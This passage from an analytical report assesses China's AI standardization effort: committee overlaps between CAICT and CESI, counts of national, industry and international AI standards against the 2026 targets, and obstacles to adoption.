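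That international effort goes through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. On 9 September 2025, before the Chinese text was final, an ITU study group registered the *Framework for benchmarking and assessment of embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The framework is very probably the counterpart of the Chinese standard, since it has the same subject and CAICT backs it, along with Huawei, Ant Group and Peng Cheng National Laboratory. It divides a benchmark into five stages, from choosing what to measure to calculating the scores. The measures include how often the robot succeeds, how often a person has to step in, and how much energy an average task takes.

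In June 2026 CAICT and State Grid, the electricity company, submitted *Proposed updates for Consent* (ITU, 2026) for a meeting that opened on 6 July. Consent is the step at which a study group declares a text ready for a last round of comments. The study group apparently didn't give consent at that meeting, because in September ITU still listed the project as under study, with a date of December 2027. ITU's overview page, *Embodied AI*, dates the framework 2025 and lists it beside finished work, which makes it look further along than it is.

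CCSA has no visible role in any of this. TC602 may have done early research on the subject, but the reports credit CAICT, its partners and MIIT/TC1. An important AI standard can now go from proposal to publication in the communications series without prominent involvement from CCSA.

### Competition between the committees

Two institutes under the same ministry, CESI and CAICT, support most of these bodies. CESI, whose staff were main drafters of the Guidelines, provides the secretariats of TC260 and of SC42, the subcommittee that prepares national AI standards. CAICT runs MIIT/TC1, the new committee for carrying out the Guidelines, and does much of the drafting in CCSA.

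The fields of work overlap in several places. MIIT/TC1's remit includes data security and information security, which are TC260's responsibility. SC42 met in May 2025 to work on grading the intelligence of AI terminals (SESEC, 2025), and CCSA's TC11 is writing security requirements for the same kind of device. These two efforts could complement each other, since one covers intelligence and the other security. The overlap is closer on AI agents. CESA's list of association standards names CESI as the lead on general requirements for agent platforms, and MIIT's March 2025 draft names CAICT as the lead on an industry standard for agent development platforms.

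Embodied AI is the most crowded field. In December 2025 MIIT set up another committee, MIIT/TC8, for humanoid robots and embodied AI. It has six working groups, including one on safety, according to an interview by Yang (2026) in China Electronics News. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that SC42 was meanwhile drafting its own guidelines for evaluating embodied AI and that CESI had released a benchmark called EIbench. CAICT has a benchmark called EAI Bench, so a robot maker could face two tests with nearly the same name from two institutes under the same ministry.

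The Standardization Law only partly prevents duplicate standards. It bars industry standards that duplicate a recommended national standard, which gives each side a reason to finish first. But the project number of SC42's evaluation text shows that it is a guidance document, so it would not displace the industry standard, and both could remain in use.

SESEC sees potential for competition between MIIT/TC1 and SC42. After MIIT/TC1's meeting in December 2025, SESEC pointed out that SC42 already had a comprehensive system of national standards and considerable influence in the corresponding international committee, while MIIT/TC1 clearly wanted to lead. By April 2026, SESEC was describing an intensifying standards race within China. This doesn't contradict Wen Ku's reference to a "clear division of responsibilities", because he was speaking about TC602 and MIIT/TC1.

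The evidence supports Wen on CCSA and MIIT/TC1, which have a working arrangement with shared meetings, shared people and a known route for results, although TC11's draft shows that the boundary between them is less clear than Wen suggested. It favours SESEC on the CAICT and CESI camps, which have rival benchmarks and similar agent projects. These camps are not in open conflict, however, since CESI helped draft CAICT's agent-platform standard and, with MIIT/TC8, has promised to improve coordination between national and industry committees. SC42 has also cancelled a project on grading embodied AI, though it is unclear whether it did so to avoid duplication.

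## How far the targets for 2026 have been met

The competing committees also keep separate counts, and the four issuers of the Guidelines do not appear to have published a running total. Published data still make it reasonably clear that two of the three targets have been met. China has almost certainly published more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI, and it has taken part in far more than 20 international ones. There seems to be no count of companies for the third target.

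### The official figures

The target of 50 covers only new standards, and the safest way to count these is to include only standards published after 2 July 2024, when the Guidelines went online. There are several official totals, but none is limited to standards published after that date. SESEC reported the two committees' figures, and Xinhua reported MIIT's August figure. Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) reported a newer figure from the ministry on 8 December.

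| Date | Body | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SC42 | More than 80 | National and industry standards developed |
| April 2026 | MIIT/TC1 | 23 | Industry standards issued |
| April 2026 | MIIT/TC1 | 261 | Standards in early research or proposed as projects |
| August 2026 | MIIT | Nearly 200 | "Key" AI standards successfully developed |
| December 2026 | MIIT | 100 or more | National and industry standards that the ministry organized companies to develop |

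Adding these numbers together would count many standards twice, since MIIT's totals presumably include much of the committees' work. The counts also start at different times. SC42 dates from March 2020, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), so its total of 80, which SESEC itself calls rough, may include four years of work from before the Guidelines.

MIIT's figure of "nearly 200" is the least useful for checking the target. The ministry gives no breakdown, starting date or definition of "key", so nobody outside it can tell how many of the standards are new. State television listed the number under governance, next to ethics review, but the standards can hardly all be about governance. The ministry's December figure is also lower than its August one, so the two must cover different things.

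MIIT/TC1's figures are clearer because they separate finished standards from plans. As of 30 December 2025, 88 of its standards had passed working-group review, 52 were waiting for MIIT's approval, 18 were under research and 22 were awaiting final approval. The last three numbers add up to 92, so they can't be a simple breakdown of the 88. The 52 were probably proposals that MIIT had not yet accepted as projects.

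By April 2026 the committee had issued 23 standards. Many were probably among the 22 awaiting final approval in December, as the benchmark for embodied AI was. The committee wants to issue another 261, but the ministry could still reject or merge some of them, and none counts toward the target until it is issued.

### A lower bound for new standards

A safer method is to start with standards that must have come out after the Guidelines. All 23 MIIT/TC1 standards qualify, because the committee first met in December 2024. Three national series can be added to these.

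The series on large models, GB/T 45288-2025, had three parts by July 2025, covering general requirements, methods for testing models, and a way to grade the maturity of a provider's services. CESI listed further parts, still in preparation, on computer vision, multimodal models (which handle text, images and other media together), code and speech.

The series on AI terminals, GB/Z 177-2026, lets buyers compare how intelligent different devices are. CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* describes two base standards, which define the grades and test methods, and seven more for phones, computers, televisions, smart glasses, vehicle cockpits, smart speakers and earphones. The seven standards on connecting AI agents, published in June 2026, form the series GB/Z 185-2026, according to Yicai.

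| Standards | Kind | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Issued through MIIT/TC1 by April 2026 | Industry | 23 |
| Large models, GB/T 45288-2025 | Recommended national | 3 |
| AI terminals, GB/Z 177-2026 | National guidance | 9 |
| Agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026 | National guidance | 7 |
| **Total** | | **42** |

This total is eight short of 50. Adding the mandatory labelling standard, the basic safety standard for generative AI and YD/T 7173-2026, which came out after MIIT/TC1's April count, brings it to 45.

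A broader count exceeds the target. On 26 June 2026, Yicai's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026) reported that China had published more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025. These should already include the three national series, so only MIIT/TC1's 23 industry standards can safely be added, giving a total of more than 63. National and industry standards are separate categories, so none are counted twice. The total leaves out everything from the second half of 2024, industry standards from other committees, and most standards published after June 2026, including the AI standards in October's large national batch.

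The main doubt is whether guidance documents (GB/Z) count as national standards. The terminal and agent series together contain 16 of them. Without those 16, the broader sum falls to just over 47, and it would fall further if the 40 include other guidance documents. YD/T 7173-2026 and the October batch would probably still bring the total above 50. Officials call both series national standards, so the government's count would almost certainly include them.

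The total also depends on how drafters divide their work. They split one system for grading devices into nine standards and another for connecting agents into seven. If each national series counted as one standard, the table's total would fall from 42 to 26. The Guidelines set no minimum size for a standard, so a short test method for earphones counts as much as the general requirements for all large models.

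Fifty standards is also a small target for MIIT. In its 2025 standards work plan, the ministry aimed to write more than 1,800 industry standards that year across all its sectors. The AI target was less than 3% of that, included national standards, and allowed about two and a half years. It was realistic for a new field, but meeting it didn't require an exceptional effort from the standards system.

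### International standards: leading and participating

The target of 20 asks only for participation in drafting, so unfinished projects count too.

In November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that the country was leading the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 on common foundations, such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular fields, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Wang's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) explains that the figure counts standards whose drafting China is leading, not published standards.

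Leading a project involves participating in it, so the figure is well above 20. Some of the 78 projects may predate the Guidelines, since the regulator gave no starting date. But fewer than 20 would remain only if at least 59 had been completed by July 2024, and the 78 don't include projects in which Chinese experts take part without leading.

Participating in 20 international standards was an easy target. In July 2025, CESI reported that Chinese experts sat on all five working groups of the main international AI committee, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. The committee had 81 standards, and a country could reach 20 by regularly commenting on its drafts, without shaping any of them very much.

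The number of standards a country leads is a better measure of its influence, but it varies greatly between organizations. Of those 81 standards, China led nine, six of which had been published, while the United States led eight and the European Union 31. In an ITU group on AI and multimedia, China led 96 of 100 projects, South Korea three and Brazil one. The ITU total shows how active Chinese organizations are there, but because so few other countries lead projects, it is weaker evidence that the rest of the world will use the results.

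The 78 therefore cover far more than the work of the main AI committee. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies coordinate the 49 projects for particular fields, such as smart logistics and water management. The figure of 78 appears to cover only ISO and IEC, so ITU standards would add to the total.

One of the 78 is better evidence of influence than the total. According to CESI vice-president Fan Kefeng, quoted by Economic Daily, EU bodies have adopted a Chinese-led standard on managing data quality for machine learning, and it has become an important reference for checking compliance with European AI rules. Another project, on AI for running cities, has experts from 16 countries.

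### The 1,000 companies

No official count of companies promoting and applying AI standards seems to exist. Checking whether the target has been met would require a list, or at least a survey, of companies that have trained staff in the standards, changed their products to comply or passed a test.

MIIT/TC1 has more than 1,000 members, but this does not show that the target of 1,000 companies applying standards has been met. An organization can join to help write standards without applying any, and some members are not companies.

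The best figures on actual use are much smaller. Just over 50 companies were piloting the agent standards, and more than 100 had joined an initiative to develop and share agent protocols by June 2026, according to Beijing News. The two groups probably overlap. Both figures cover only one series of standards, and companies may be applying others without reporting it.

China had more than 6,600 core AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Economic Daily. The target of 1,000 is about 15% of that number, and the pool of possible participants is much larger because hospitals, banks and manufacturers also use AI standards. The government may well have reached the target, especially if attending a training session is enough, but it hasn't published the evidence.

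### From publication to use

The seven documents in the agent series give companies a common design, but competing platforms still have to adopt it, and the standards may have little effect on the market until they do. Days after the series came out, Han Xia, a senior member of an MIIT advisory committee, told a conference in Beijing that identity and protocol standards for agents were still not unified and that safety governance needed work, Yicai reported. CAICT vice-president Wang Zhiqin said at the same event that the industry was still at an exploratory stage.

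CESI's 2025 report described low adoption of AI among manufacturers, a shortage of staff who understand both AI and production, and many "dumb devices" that collect little data. A factory with machines like these can't do much with even a good standard for industrial large models.

Large customers can speed up adoption. CESI has built a benchmark, LMBench, alongside the national standards on large models, and by July 2025 it had tested models from ten organizations, including Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile. The results went into a whitelist of models for state-owned enterprises. CESI was also helping the oil company Sinopec and State Grid choose models. If such buyers prefer models that pass, the tests give developers a commercial reason to follow these standards, much as CCSA's certificates do for its database standards.

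MIIT official Fan Bin accepts that publishing standards is only the start. In June 2026 Fan said the ministry would run campaigns to help companies implement key AI standards, select model products and solutions for others to copy, and promote standards in industry, farming, transport and healthcare. For agents, the drafters had already built a prototype and verified its main functions, and an open-source community was growing around it. Xinhua reported that SC42 handed out the first nodes for agent identity codes at a July meeting on the series, so at least one part of the series had begun to operate. MIIT/TC1 also plans demonstration zones where companies apply its standards.

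These plans are sensible but contain no measure of success. According to Yicai's *《上海市人工智能标准体系建设指南 （2026—2028年）》印发* (2026), Shanghai's own guide for 2026 to 2028 sets drafting targets but also aims for key standards to reach an application rate of at least 80% by 2028. The report doesn't explain how officials will calculate the rate, and a generous method could make it meaningless. Still, unlike the national target of 50 standards, the rate is a goal for use.

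The total number of standards also doesn't show their quality. MIIT's 2025 work plan sets a 12-month limit on drafting all new industry standards, which helps them keep pace with AI but leaves less time to check whether a test gives consistent results in different laboratories. Under the same plan, committees should test important technical requirements, track how well standards work, and revise or withdraw outdated ones. Figures on revisions and withdrawals would be a better indicator of quality than another count of published standards.

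The total is an even weaker measure of progress on safety. Some of MIIT/TC1's approved standards define the boundaries of the AI industry and classify its companies, which is useful for statistics but does not make models safer. The 2025 work plan's instructions to standards bodies for implementing the Guidelines list chips, data, large models, embodied AI and industrial applications, but not safety and governance, though a separate item on information technology mentions safety governance.

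Some of the planned standards directly concern safety. CESI lists a project for evaluating the alignment of large language models, but it is only a guidance document, like most of the large-model projects on the list.

### Plans beyond 2026

The issuers do not appear to have published a newer edition of the Guidelines or a final tally. CSET had seen no 2025 edition by October 2025, when it published its translation. The target runs to the end of 2026, so the issuers may still publish an official result in 2027.

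The market regulator and MIIT are also running a larger campaign for national standards. Yicai reported in July 2026 that the campaign covers 146 AI projects, nearly three times the original target for national and industry standards combined. Their subjects include world models (systems that predict how an environment will change), computing infrastructure, large models for steel and construction, and AI safety in finance, education and healthcare.

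MIIT has also drafted a separate guide for humanoid robots, which it opened for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua, the draft aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. It doesn't replace the AI Guidelines, but like them it sets targets for the number of standards and companies.
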